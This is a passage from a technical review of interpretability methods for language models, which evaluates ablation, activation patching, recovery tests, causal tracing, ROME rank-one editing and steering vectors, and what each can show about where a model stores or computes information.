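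For comparison, she drew 1,000 random sets of five heads, which averaged 0.029 nats, and 1,000 sets from the same layers as the chosen heads, which averaged 0.051. No set in either group matched the chosen five. If k of B random sets do at least as well, the estimated p-value is

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

which is 1/1,001 here, or about 0.001.

This shows that the five heads are unusually important for copying, but not that they are specialised for it. Removing them also worsened performance on the sums by about 0.27 nats. The difference in harm between the two tasks (0.139) was larger than for most random sets of heads (p = 0.078), but it shrank to 0.056 in a planned repeat with 500 examples (p = 0.274). On DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the chosen heads did appear to be specialised (p = 0.001).

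Accuracy would have been misleading here, because accuracy on the sums was already zero, so any head that reduced copying accuracy would have looked perfectly specialised. All these results come from zero ablation, and Huang did not check whether they hold under mean or resample ablation.

### A test sequence for a repair map

The natural order for testing a repair map is to start with the tests that need the fewest resources. Each test addresses a different explanation of why performance returned.

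1. Insert the intact model's own activation where the map's output will go, and confirm that the model's output doesn't change. Check too that the disturbance alters only what it should. This rules out faulty code.
2. Choose the metric and the pass mark in advance, and measure performance on new prompts with a score that has room to move in both directions. This rules out guessing, floor effects and a lucky choice among many results. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) shows why the pass mark matters. When its experimenters patched activations to change one digit of a sum, the other digits survived in 92.2% of cases, which might have passed for a precise effect. But the change in the target digit failed the checks they had set beforehand.
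3. Compare the map with the best constant vector, and with the map's own output on the wrong prompt. This rules out a repair that only removes the harm done by the disturbance. In *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026), restoring activations from the same item gave a recovery fraction near or above 1 in every model, but activations from other items gave a negative average. The restored activations must therefore have held information about the particular item.
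4. Fit the same kind of map to layers with random weights and to shuffled answers. This rules out a map that does the task itself.
5. Freeze the later components that might act as backups. This rules out self-repair as the source of the recovery.
6. Repeat the comparison with another kind of disturbance. If two maps change places when averages replace zeros, the ranking reflects how well each map copes with the damage.
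7. If the claim concerns one behaviour, test the map on unrelated tasks and fit similar maps at other sites in nearby layers. This rules out a general improvement that any repair in that part of the network would bring.
8. Change one variable before the gap, by swapping part of the stream between two prompts, and compare how the intact and repaired models respond. This can rule out a map that produces the right answers from different intermediate quantities. It needs Quirke's same-computation and same-answer controls, and a network with a known mechanism to show that the swap can work at all.

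A map may still pass the first seven tests by relying on patterns in ordinary text. Suppose the deleted layers read two numbers from the stream and pass on the first, and in ordinary text the second is always twice the first. The calibration inputs are then (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6), with outputs 1, 2 and 3. The correct coefficients are 1 and 0, but ridge regression with a weak penalty on large coefficients gives about 0.2 and 0.4. These work equally well on every ordinary input. For (3, 6), the map gives 0.6 + 2.4 = 3.

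If the experimenter changes only the second number, to give (3, 7), the intact layers still output 3, but the map outputs 0.6 + 2.8 = 3.4. So the ninth test is to make small changes to the stream in the intact model, one direction at a time, and check whether the original layers respond as the map's coefficients predict. This rules out a map that has learned which numbers tend to occur together instead of which ones the layers use.

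Even correct predictions here would describe only the combined effect of the missing layers on the stream. The map has no corresponding states to compare with the intermediate steps between those layers, so finding those steps requires interventions inside the original layers of the intact model.

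## What can recovery tests diagnose?

An engineer diagnosing a model's wrong answer wants to know what information is missing, where it could be put back, and whether the fault arose there. A recovery test directly shows where it could be put back, because the test puts something back at a site and checks whether the right answer returns. It gives much less evidence about what information is missing, and often none about whether the fault arose at that site.

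A three-stage calculation shows the difference. The first stage passes on a number, the second doubles it and the third adds 3, so an input of 5 should become 10 and then 13. Suppose the second stage is faulty and triples its input, so the answer is 15 + 3 = 18. The table shows what happens if someone overwrites the value after one of the stages.

| Value inserted | Site | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
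| None | – | 18 |
| 5 | After the first stage | 18 |
| 10 | After the second stage | 13 |
| 13 | After the third stage | 13 |
| 10/3 | After the first stage | 13 |

With the correct values (5, 10 and 13), performance recovers at the faulty stage and at every later site. A researcher who tests every site can therefore find the fault at the earliest one that works, but success at a single site shows only that the fault is there or earlier. If the value is chosen only to produce the right answer, as in the last row, success doesn't show even that, because such a value can also work at a site before the fault.

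When researchers damage a model deliberately, they can copy the correct values from the intact model. When an intact model gets a question wrong, they have no correct run of that prompt to copy, so they borrow activations from other prompts or fit new ones. Transformers also lack the simple order of this example, because the residual stream carries some features past many layers unchanged while later layers compute new ones.

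### Right answers from failed reasoning

Models usually solve more math problems if they first write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, asked whether a chain that ends in a wrong answer still contains what the model needs for the right one. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, as follows:

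1. Ask the model to reason step by step, and store the residual stream at every token of the chain, in every second layer and the last.
2. Give the model the same problem, but tell it to answer only with the final number.
3. At the last token of this second prompt, replace the stream at one layer with a stored vector from the same layer.
4. Let the model continue writing, and check the last number in its output.

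They repeated steps 2 to 4 for every stored vector.

| Share of problems solved | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning step by step | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| Answering at once | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| At least one patch gives the right answer | 99.5% | 99.7% |

Llama's own chains ended in a wrong answer on 211 problems. For 205 of these, at least one patch gave the right answer.

The last row of the table is a generous count because a single successful patch is enough for a problem to count as recovered. In Llama, a chain of 150 tokens allows about 2,400 patches. If each had an independent 1-in-500 chance of success, 99% of problems would count as recovered. Real patches aren't independent, and they succeed more often than that. The median success rate within a failed chain was 8.1%. When a correct chain was paired at random with a failed one, the correct chain had the higher success rate about 82%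 of the time. But failed chains come mostly from harder problems, where any patch would be less likely to work.

To check that the content of the vectors mattered, Mehrafarin and colleagues took about 65,000 patches that had worked in Llama, from 100 problems. They rotated each vector away from its original direction without changing its length:

rotated vector = ‖h‖ (α·ĥ + √(1 − α²)·û)

Here h is the original vector, ĥ is its direction, û is a random direction perpendicular to it, and α is the cosine similarity between the original and new vectors. At α = 0, the new vector has no component along ĥ.

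| α | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches that still work | 100% | 82.5% | 67.0% | 33.3% | 20.7% |

They conclude that about a fifth of the effect comes from disturbing the model at all and the rest from the content of the vectors. This conclusion is weakened by testing only patches that had already worked, which guaranteed the 100% success rate. Even if real and random vectors each worked a fifth of the time, replacing only the successful real vectors with random ones would lower success from 100% to 20%.

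A fair comparison would test real and random vectors at all sites, including those where the original patch failed. Across all sites, real patches worked 19.6% of the time in early layers and about 30% in middle and late ones. Random vectors would probably score below 20.7% across all sites, because the selected patches come disproportionately from easy problems. The experiment excluded the failed patches because random vectors might succeed there by chance, but a baseline needs to count those successes. We also don't know how many of the 100 problems random vectors would solve under the "at least one patch" rule. There were about 650 successful patches per problem on average, so if random vectors worked in a fifth of those cases, they would average about 130 successes per problem.

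The text the model writes after a patch suggests what the patch does. Llama was right 62.5% of the time when it went on to write out a full solution, but 10.8% of the time when it gave only a short answer, which is not much better than without a patch. Patches from the first quarter of a chain worked more often than those from the last quarter (33.6% against 22.0%), and patches from verbs worked more often than those from numbers about to enter a calculation (41.8% against 13.2%). If the vectors held the solution, the later ones should work best, since they come after most of the arithmetic.

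Many patches may therefore just undo the instruction to answer at once, letting the model solve the problem from scratch. When the model had enough room to write, patching at the best single combination of position and layer recovered 80% of problems, close to the model's usual score with step-by-step reasoning. In a problem about how long cat food would last, the original chain left out the fact that there were three cats. A patch from the word "need", near the start of the chain, led the model to write a new solution that counted all three.

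In such cases there may be no missing information to find, because the model only needed another attempt. One could test this by letting it write the same number of new chains without a patch and counting the problems it solves at least once. The experiment also can't show where a chain went wrong, because the patches go into a different prompt. Sometimes reading the chain is enough to find the error. In a problem about a plane, the failed chain reached the right answer of 5 hours and then subtracted 3.

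### A different site for each failure

*When Skills Fail to Compose* patches the failing prompt itself. A "skill" here is a block of 20 learned vectors placed before the input to make an otherwise unchanged model transform a string of digits. One block shifts 26647378 to the left to give 66473782, and another swaps neighbouring digits to turn that into 66747328. Nearly all the skills work alone. When two blocks precede the same input, mean accuracy across the four models tested is between 0.9% and 6.4%. If the model instead applies one skill and then receives its own output with the second, accuracy is between 88.2% and 100%.

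The experimenters collected cases in which the first skill's effect had disappeared. Each case was one pair of skills from one training run. They copied the residual stream at one layer from a prompt where the first skill still worked into the failing prompt, over the digits, the equals sign or both. They chose the donor prompt, layer and token positions separately for each case, then measured accuracy on new inputs. On the three smaller models, accuracy rose by at least 10 points in 19 of 30 cases. In 18 of those 19, accuracy was also at least 10 points higher than when they copied from a prompt with the wrong first skill. The intervention failed in both cases on the largest model.

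So a transplant can often resupply something useful, and it matters which skill it comes from, but it is less clear what was missing. In 12 of the 19 successes, the donor prompt had already applied a second operation whose result determines the required answer. In some of these, every digit in the donor's answer was the opposite of the correct one. Such a transplant may supply nearly the whole answer instead of the lost first step. Some recoveries were also small, with one reaching only 11.4% accuracy.

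The best site varied from case to case. When the experimenters looked for one setting per model, layer 15 at the digits was best for every model, but the settings chosen case by case matched it in only 4 of 39 cases, which included nine from a wider search on the largest model. The shared setting beat every control in only 7 of the 39. The experimenters measured this with a logit difference instead of written answers, so the 7 and the 19 are not comparable. In a test of necessity, they averaged out the coordinates that best revealed the first skill at the equals sign, and that skill's accuracy did not change in any of the 32 cases.

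A successful restoration doesn't reveal, in the paper's words, "the pathway of natural failure". A failed search rules out only the interventions tested and doesn't show that the fault is spread across the network.

Even a nearly complete recovery can tell us little about the mechanism. In a second task, the skills edited a name or a total in a record. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the second edit appeared in 99.5% of outputs when its skill was used alone and in 9.7% when another skill came first. Preventing all later positions from attending to the first skill's block, at every layer, raised the rate from 9.7% to 99.0%. But with that block hidden, the model is in effect using the second skill alone at a slightly later position, which works 98.8% of the time. The recovery shows that the second edit works without the first, which was already known.

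Limiting the intervention to some layers doesn't locate the fault either. On the smallest model, hiding the first skill only from the second skill's block raised the share of outputs with the second edit by 44.2 percentage points. Hiding it in only the first third of the layers raised the share by 39.4 points. According to the paper, this shows where the intervention is effective, but not where the unmodified model's loss originates.

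Changing the suspected cause was more informative than repairing its effects. The experimenters retrained the digit skills to tolerate unrelated material in the prompt, then replaced the second skill with an equal number of random vectors of the same lengths. On two Qwen models, the first skill survived the random vectors but not the trained second skill in 25 and 23 of 27 pairs. Adding vectors of that size is therefore not enough to explain the loss on those models, though the result was much weaker on the other two.

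They also trained skills alongside particular partners. On the smallest model, median accuracy was 98.0% with those partners but only 12.7% with separately trained blocks for the same operations. Success evidently depended on the particular vectors as well as the operation they performed. These experiments narrow down what triggers the failure but don't show where in the network it occurs.

### Inferring the damage from the errors

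A diagnosis is easier to judge when the researcher has caused the fault. In *Recovering Lesion Parameters from Aphasic Picture Naming Error Profiles*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) damaged LLaVA-Vicuna 13B, an open model that answers questions about images, to imitate aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. For each lesion, they chose one of the 40 layers in its language model and a share of that layer's units, then multiplied those units' weights by 1 + ε, where ε is random noise with a standard deviation between 1 and 2.

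Each of the 4,840 resulting versions was asked to name 175 drawings. A second network then estimated the layer, the share of units and the noise level from the answers. Its inputs included how often the version was right, how often it made each of six kinds of error, and many features of the text.

| Quantity inferred | Result | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Share of units damaged | R² of 0.57 | – |
| Noise level | R² of 0.315 | – |
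| Exact layer | 14.8% correct | 2.5% |
| Layer to within five either way | 77.6% correct | 27.5% |

The damage's severity could therefore be partly recovered, but its location only roughly. One in eleven settings changed no units, so there was no damaged layer to find, but this explains only a small part of the low score for identifying the exact layer. The first three layers were easier to identify, at 36.1%.

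Yang and colleagues then applied the inferred damage to a fresh copy of the model. The new pattern of errors closely matched the original in 81.4% of cases, and matches were about as common when the inferred layer was wrong as when it was exactly right. In a repeat of the test, 79.9% matched. Using a random layer with the inferred severity lowered this to 62.8%, and using the inferred layer with average severity lowered it to 42.4%. A diagnosis that is a few layers off therefore works about as well as an exact one, but one that ignores location does worse. The test is also fairly lenient, since many cases still matched when either the inferred layer or the inferred severity was replaced.

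They suggest that many layers perform equivalent computations, but accept that the second network may have lacked the features it needed. Alternatively, two layers may do different jobs that are both necessary for naming a picture, in which case damage to either could produce the same errors. Reproducing the errors shows that the inferred damage would be enough to cause them, but not that this damage occurred.

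### Repairing the heads that changed least

Pruning, in the narrower sense of setting individual weights or groups of weights to zero, also leaves a known fault. In *Restoring Pruned Large Language Models via Lost Component Compensation*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prune matrices in the attention and feed-forward parts of a model, then repair only some attention heads. The fault therefore does not necessarily lie where the repair is made.

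To choose the heads, they compare each head's outputs in the intact and pruned models and find the main direction of the difference. They add the average difference along this direction to the pruned head's output on a question. They then use a linear classifier to predict whether this corrected output belongs with the intact head's output for the question plus its correct response or for the question plus a similar but wrong response. They keep the 10% to 25% of heads with the most accurate classifiers.

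The repair adds a vector to each chosen head's output:

c = β₁v₁ + β₂v₂ + … + b

The vectors v₁, v₂, … are the directions in which pruning changed the head, and the numbers β₁, β₂, … and the vector b are learned in training. Once training ends, c is a constant like Li and Janson's, so it can't restore information about a particular question. There are as many directions as entries in the head's output, so a suitable choice of β can produce any vector, and the repair need not resemble what pruning removed.

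Even so, the gains are large. The table gives average accuracy on seven question sets after training on general instructions, and the recovery fractions calculated from those averages.

| Model and weights removed | Intact | Pruned | Repaired | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, half, individually | 59.99 | 54.09 | 58.83 | 0.80 |
| LLaMA-7B, half, in a fixed pattern | 59.99 | 48.99 | 55.00 | 0.55 |
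| LLaMA-7B, a fifth, in whole blocks | 59.99 | 57.54 | 59.76 | 0.91 |
| LLaMA-13B, half, individually | 62.57 | 59.43 | 62.46 | 0.96 |
| LLaMA-13B, half, in a fixed pattern | 62.57 | 53.32 | 57.67 | 0.47 |
| LLaMA-13B, a fifth, in whole blocks | 62.57 | 60.21 | 63.41 | 1.36 |

In the last row, the repaired model outperforms the intact one, so training must have added something that pruning had not removed. The model in the first row had a perplexity of 5.68 on Wikipedia text when intact, 7.26 after pruning and 6.93 after repair, a recovery fraction of only 0.21.

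Feng and colleagues did compare their choice of heads with a random one, on the same LLaMA-7B model.

| Heads repaired | Average accuracy | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.09 | 0 |
| Random | 57.57 | 0.59 |
| Smallest change, by KL divergence | 57.92 | 0.65 |
| Smallest change, by squared difference | 58.14 | 0.69 |
| Chosen by the classifier | 58.83 | 0.80 |

Repairing random heads achieved 73% of the full gain, and the classifier's choice of heads added 1.26 points. Without error bars, we can't tell how much of that difference is chance. The middle rows are the most useful for diagnosis, because repairing the heads whose outputs pruning had changed least worked at least as well as repairing random heads. Evidently, repairing a head can work well even if pruning did more harm elsewhere.

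### Wording the diagnosis

These results support the following claims about where a repair works or how severe the damage is. A claim about where the fault arose would need the further evidence in the last column.

| Study | Supported claim | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Mehrafarin and colleagues | For 99.5% of GSM8K problems, copying at least one state from Llama's written reasoning into an answer-only prompt leads to the right answer | Patches into the failed chain itself that show at which step it went wrong, and that outperform unpatched retries |
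| *When Skills Fail to Compose* | On three small models, a transplant chosen for each case raises accuracy by at least 10 points in 19 of 30 failures | A site where restoring the state repairs most failures, and where disturbing a working prompt reproduces them |
| Yang and colleagues | In LLaVA-Vicuna 13B, naming errors partly reveal how severely one layer was damaged, and usually its position to within five layers | A test that gives different results for neighbouring layers with equally severe damage |
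| Feng and colleagues | Adding trained constants to selected heads restores 80% of the average accuracy that LLaMA-7B lost when half its weights were individually removed | Restoring the original weights of one component at a time, to measure how much of the loss each one caused |

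## Does recovered or changed behaviour show where to edit a model?

Some of what a language model has learned is wrong or out of date, and retraining the whole model to correct one fact is expensive. Engineers would rather change a few weights, but they have to decide which ones. One approach is to damage the model's representation of a fact, find the site where restoring a single activation best repairs the damage, and edit the weights there. This approach assumes that the best site for a repair is also the best site for an edit. Early results seemed to support this assumption, but later experiments have mostly produced evidence against it.

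### Causal tracing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching that uses added noise as the disturbance. GPT-2 XL, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The researchers added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The noise had three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. They then restored clean activations at one layer and token at a time and measured how much the probability of "Seattle" rose.

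Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 points, a recovery fraction of about 0.47. At the same token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Restoration also worked well in the last layers at the end of the prompt, as expected, since the model is about to answer there.

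Meng and colleagues then restored the stream while keeping the feed-forward blocks at that token fixed at their noisy outputs. Restoring the lowest layers no longer helped, so the effect of restoring them must depend on feed-forward blocks in higher layers. The researchers therefore hypothesised that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers respond to the subject by writing its properties to the stream, and that attention later copies these properties to the end of the prompt.

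### Rank-one editing

To test the hypothesis, they tried to overwrite facts in those blocks, using a method they called Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. It treats the block's output matrix W as a memory that turns a "key" into a "value". The key k is the activation in the block's hidden layer at the subject's last token, averaged over short random texts that end with the subject. The value v is an output vector that makes the model give the new answer. ROME finds v by gradient descent, with a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "The Space Needle is a". The new matrix is

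Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

C measures how the hidden units vary together in ordinary text, and Λ is a vector proportional to the gap between the new value and the old one. The added matrix has rank one, so for any input it adds only a multiple of Λ to the output. Among all the changes that map k exactly to v, this one changes the outputs for ordinary text least, in squared error.

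Suppose W has a single row, (1, 1), the key is (2, 1), and C is the identity matrix. The output for this key is 3, and we want 8. Then Λ = 5/5 = 1, and the new row is (1, 1) + (2, 1) = (3, 2), which gives 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8. A key at right angles to the first, such as (−1, 2), gives 1 both before and after the edit. But for the similar key (1, 1), the output rises from 2 to 5, so an edit to one subject can also change the outputs for subjects with similar keys.

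ROME made a false answer more probable than the true one in nearly every case, on both GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. Edits worked best at the subject's last token, and edits at layer 18, close to where tracing had found the largest effects, carried over best to rephrased prompts. Meng and colleagues took this to confirm that the middle feed-forward blocks store facts.

The success of an edit at one site is weak evidence for that conclusion. The formula makes the output for the key equal v, whatever W held before. If the row in the example had started as (0, 0), holding nothing, the formula would have given (3.2, 1.6), and the output would again be 8. Because gradient descent chooses v for its effect on the model's answer, much as in task-loss matching, the edit requires only that later layers can turn some vector at that site into the new answer. The match between tracing and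 editing across layers is better evidence, but it compares averages over many facts.

### Does tracing predict which edits succeed?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, made the comparison one fact at a time. They selected 652 facts that GPT-J knew, traced each of them, and edited each with ROME at nine different layers. For every fact and layer they recorded the recovery fraction from tracing and a rewrite score:

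rewrite score = (probability of new answer after edit − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

In GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME edits by default, and close to zero at most other layers. If facts were easiest to overwrite where the model stores them, a larger tracing effect at a layer should go with a higher rewrite score. Tracing also placed many facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and a related method edit, but edits in that range changed those facts too.

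In a linear regression, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite score. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

The rewrite scores may have left little for tracing to predict. They averaged above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so much of the variance that the layer explains probably comes from failures in the last layer. However, the result also held for rephrased prompts and for the effect on similar subjects, and the researchers repeated the analysis with three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In these tests the layer alone explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much more to explain, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

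The clearest positive relationship was in a task designed to resemble tracing, where the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise on the subject. Even in that task, always editing an early-to-middle layer would have worked better than using the tracing results to choose a layer.

These findings are compatible with the averages Meng and colleagues reported. If edits work best in the middle layers for every fact, and tracing points to the middle layers for most facts, both averages will peak there. But for a fact that traces to layer 20, editing layer 20 may work no better than editing layer 6.

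### Where information is and where to change it

Hase and colleagues argue that tracing and editing answer different questions, not that tracing is wrong. Researchers use tracing to find which activations carry information about a fact as the model processes a prompt. To edit the model, they need to know where a change to the weights would best alter the answer. In the faulty three-stage calculation described earlier, overwriting the value after the third stage corrected an error made in the second. An edit to a late layer can likewise override what earlier layers have written.

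If tracing and editing answer different questions, as this reply claims, the negative result doesn't count against tracing. But successful edits, which seemed to support tracing results, can't confirm them either.

Why edits work across so many layers is still unclear. Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had made a similar conjecture about the middle layers, citing evidence that transformer layers can be swapped with little effect on behaviour. But Hase and colleagues cite evidence that swapping layers does great damage, which would make it surprising if a fact could enter the residual stream at almost any layer, and they leave the question open.

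Newer work supports tracing as a rough guide. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), layers and word positions with larger average tracing effects also gave better and more specific edits. This is again a comparison of averages, so it doesn't contradict the fact-by-fact result. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in blank positions over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Tracing and editing both pointed to early-to-middle feed-forward blocks at the subject's last token, as in ordinary models. But the best layers for editing only partly overlapped with those identified by tracing, so Park and Jo chose their edit layers by trying them.

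### Editing heads chosen at random

The reverse inference goes from a successful edit to a claim about where the model represents something. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested it on truthfulness. They began with an existing method that trains a linear probe on each of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B, an open instruction-tuned model, to predict whether an answer is truthful. The method selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes and adds to each one a vector pointing from its average activation on false answers to its average on true ones.

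Wang and Veitch compared these heads with 16 random sets of 16 heads, with vectors computed the same way. They scored the model's answers by multiplying a rating for truthfulness by a rating for informativeness, so a model couldn't score well by giving noncommittal answers. The chosen heads did much better than the random sets (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), many of which had no noticeable effect. Most researchers would take this as good evidence that the chosen heads are special.

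But the vectors came from the same activations as the probes, so a head with an inaccurate probe probably also received a poor vector. To separate the quality of the site from the quality of the edit, Wang and Veitch looked for the best possible edit at each site. They trained edits of the form

new stream = old stream + (a · o) W b

where o holds the outputs of all the heads in a layer, W is the matrix that writes them to the stream, and a and b are learned vectors. The entries of b are zero except at the heads under test. The training objective raises the probability of truthful answers relative to false ones, up to a set margin.

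With trained edits, the 16 chosen heads did about as well as fine-tuning without restricting it to particular heads. The random heads often did just as well. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five matched the unrestricted fine-tuning. None of the five had an accurate probe.

The chosen heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to assign probabilities to answers it is given. The site also mattered to some extent, since 19 of the 24 single heads fell short, and the experiment covers only one behaviour in one model. It is still a strong counterexample, because editing any one of several unrelated heads matched fine-tuning across the model, and such a match is about as much support as editing could give to a claim of localisation.

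The training probably produces the change, and the head only provides a way into the residual stream. Similarly, when pruned models were repaired, trained vectors at random heads achieved most of the gain. An edit that works at a chosen site therefore needs to be compared with equally well-trained edits elsewhere before it counts as evidence about that site.

### The link between edits and patches

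Makelov and colleagues offer a more detailed explanation of why rank-one edits succeed in layers that don't seem to store the fact. They show that such an edit is closely related to patching along a single direction, which can work through a normally dormant pathway.

Let x be the activation in a feed-forward block's hidden layer. A rank-one edit adds abᵀ to the output matrix W, which changes the block's output by

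(b · x) a

The vector b determines what the edit reads from the hidden layer, and a determines what it writes to the stream. Patching along a direction v, with activation x′ from another run, changes the output by

(v · x′ − v · x) Wv

The patch and the rank-one edit both add a fixed vector multiplied by a number computed from the hidden layer. If x′ is zero and v can have any length, the patch is identical to a rank-one edit with a = Wv and b = −v.

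For a given ROME edit, the task is then to find one vector v that can replace both a and b. The nullspace of W makes this easier, because adding a nullspace vector to v changes what the patch reads without changing what it writes. The nullspace part of v can therefore detect the subject while the rest produces the new answer.

In GPT-2 XL, patching along one direction in the hidden layer closely reproduced ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35. When the researchers removed the nullspace part of that direction, every rewrite score fell below 0.001. They also proved the converse, that any such patch has a matching rank-one edit, which changes the block's output by the same amount at the patched token. Unlike a patch, an edit applies at every token, but in their tests this made a negligible difference to the model's predictions.

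A rank-one edit can connect a direction that identifies the subject to an output that the block would not normally write. It can do this whether or not the block helped recall the original fact, which would explain why Hase and colleagues found that edits worked almost everywhere. Makelov and colleagues add that such a pathway is not a problem for editing, since the purpose of an edit is to change the model. However, the edit's success does not show that the fact was in the edited layer.

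### Control as a goal and as a measure

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* that intervention is a fundamental goal of interpretability, and that a good explanation should let us change the model's behaviour in the way it predicts. If a feature represents yoga, for example, turning it up should make the model write about yoga. *ObserverBench* (2026) takes a similar approach, testing whether an estimate of a model's mechanism supports an intervention chosen in advance.

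There are good reasons for this. Someone who only wants to control a model may not need a unique explanation of it. Trying to control the model also exposes some false explanations. Bhalla and colleagues found that a sparse autoencoder feature labelled as references to coffee sometimes stood for beans as well, so turning it up didn't reliably produce references to coffee. Their linear probes identified every topic with 100% accuracy but steered the models less well than simpler methods, probably because the probes had learned accidental features of the training sentences.

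One study tested interventions meant to make four small open models mention ten simple topics. It used 210 open-ended prompts and checked whether the topic appeared in the text and whether the text still made sense. The best methods were two lenses, which convert activations from before the last layer into token probabilities. They inserted the topic in roughly 50% to 60% of cases while keeping coherence within one point of its normal average. Stronger interventions led to repetition. On the three models that could follow instructions, asking for the topic gave a better balance of success and coherence than any internal intervention.

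The success of plain prompting counts against the idea that control measures understanding, because a person can write a prompt without knowing anything about the model's activations. Edits made with sparse autoencoders and lenses changed the activations in almost perpendicular directions, even when both produced the desired topic, so success doesn't identify one direction as the model's own representation of the topic. Successful control mainly shows that the intervention works, although failed control can show that a label is wrong or that an intervention is too crude.

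### Steering across 36 models

If a method is judged by how well it controls a model, it matters whether it keeps working on new models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested this on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. The original studies of these methods had used only a few models.

Two of the methods try to replace the examples in a prompt with a vector. One is the function vector, which Quirke also used. Here the researchers add up the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts with examples such as "France: Paris", then add the resulting vector to the residual stream on a prompt without examples. They select the heads with a recovery test, in which they give the model uninformative examples, insert one head's average output from good prompts, and measure how far this restores the right answer. The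 other is the task vector, which is the whole residual stream at one layer, copied from a prompt with examples, so it requires no selection of heads.

Da Silva and colleagues tried both on 11 tasks, including antonyms, past tenses and translation. The table gives the share of model–task combinations in which the vector reached a given fraction of the model's accuracy with five examples.

| Fraction of five-example accuracy | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
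|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

These are best-case figures, because each uses the layer that worked best for that model and task. The best layer varied widely, and some models did not respond at any layer. But task vectors worked reasonably well on all seven tested models with at least 13 billion parameters.

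The number of heads needed also varied. For naming capitals in Mistral-7B-v0.3, the function vector had no useful effect until it combined 128 heads, about a tenth of the total, and it kept improving up to 512. The method assumes that a few heads carry the task, but ranking heads by recovery can't test this assumption, because some heads will always rank highest even if the task needs many more.

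However, failure to steer does not prove that the selected heads are irrelevant. Searching over the vector's strength and the number of heads raised the share of combinations at the 90% level from 20% to 52%, so the default settings caused many of the failures.

The third method, DoLa, tries to make answers more factual by favouring tokens whose probability grows between an earlier layer and the last. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it raised the accuracy of the original 7-billion-parameter Llama from 26% to 32%. Most of the other nine models tested hardly improved, and Qwen 2 72B fell from 44% to 39%. DoLa assumes that factual knowledge builds up gradually across layers, but in the models examined, right and wrong answers began to gain probability at the same layer.

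Da Silva and colleagues looked for differences in architecture and training that might explain the variation but found no clear pattern. For now, anyone who wants to steer a new model has to test the method on that model.

### What an editor should check

Checking whether the model gives the new answer to the edited prompt is the easiest test of an edit and the least informative about its quality, as Meng and colleagues' results for GPT-2 XL show. The first two columns give the share of cases in which the model preferred the new, false answer. The last gives the share in which it still preferred the true answer for a similar subject that the edit should not have affected.

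| | Edited prompt | Rephrased prompt | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

All three methods look almost perfect in the first column. The rephrased prompts show that limited fine-tuning often taught the model to respond to only one wording. The similar subjects show that ordinary fine-tuning changed many facts it should have left alone. These scores should be compared with those of the unedited model, which gets only 78.1% in the last column.

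How much damage a test detects also depends on which unrelated facts it includes. On another test set, where the facts to preserve had nothing to do with the edited subject, the model scored 24.2% before editing and 23.2% after ordinary fine-tuning, so the test showed almost no damage. The small numerical example suggests that spillover is most likely for subjects that resemble the edited one.

Generalisation should also include statements that follow from the new fact. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris should also place it in France, but Makelov and colleagues note that edits often fail to have such effects. ROME's edits also work in only one direction. Changing how the model completes "The Space Needle is in" doesn't change its answer to a question about Seattle's most famous landmark. Changing that answer takes a separate edit.

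In Park and Jo's experiments, edits to masked diffusion models succeeded when the new answer was a single token but deteriorated sharply as answers grew longer. ROME's original benchmark would hardly have revealed this, because about 98% of its new answers are a single token for the model LLaDA. Performance fell because the edits had been optimised only for a completely blank answer, while the model also has to continue from partly filled ones. Including partly filled answers in the optimisation restored much of the performance. Fluency is also worth checking, because fifteen volunteers who compared texts from edited models found ROME's more consistent with the new fact than those from limited fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent.

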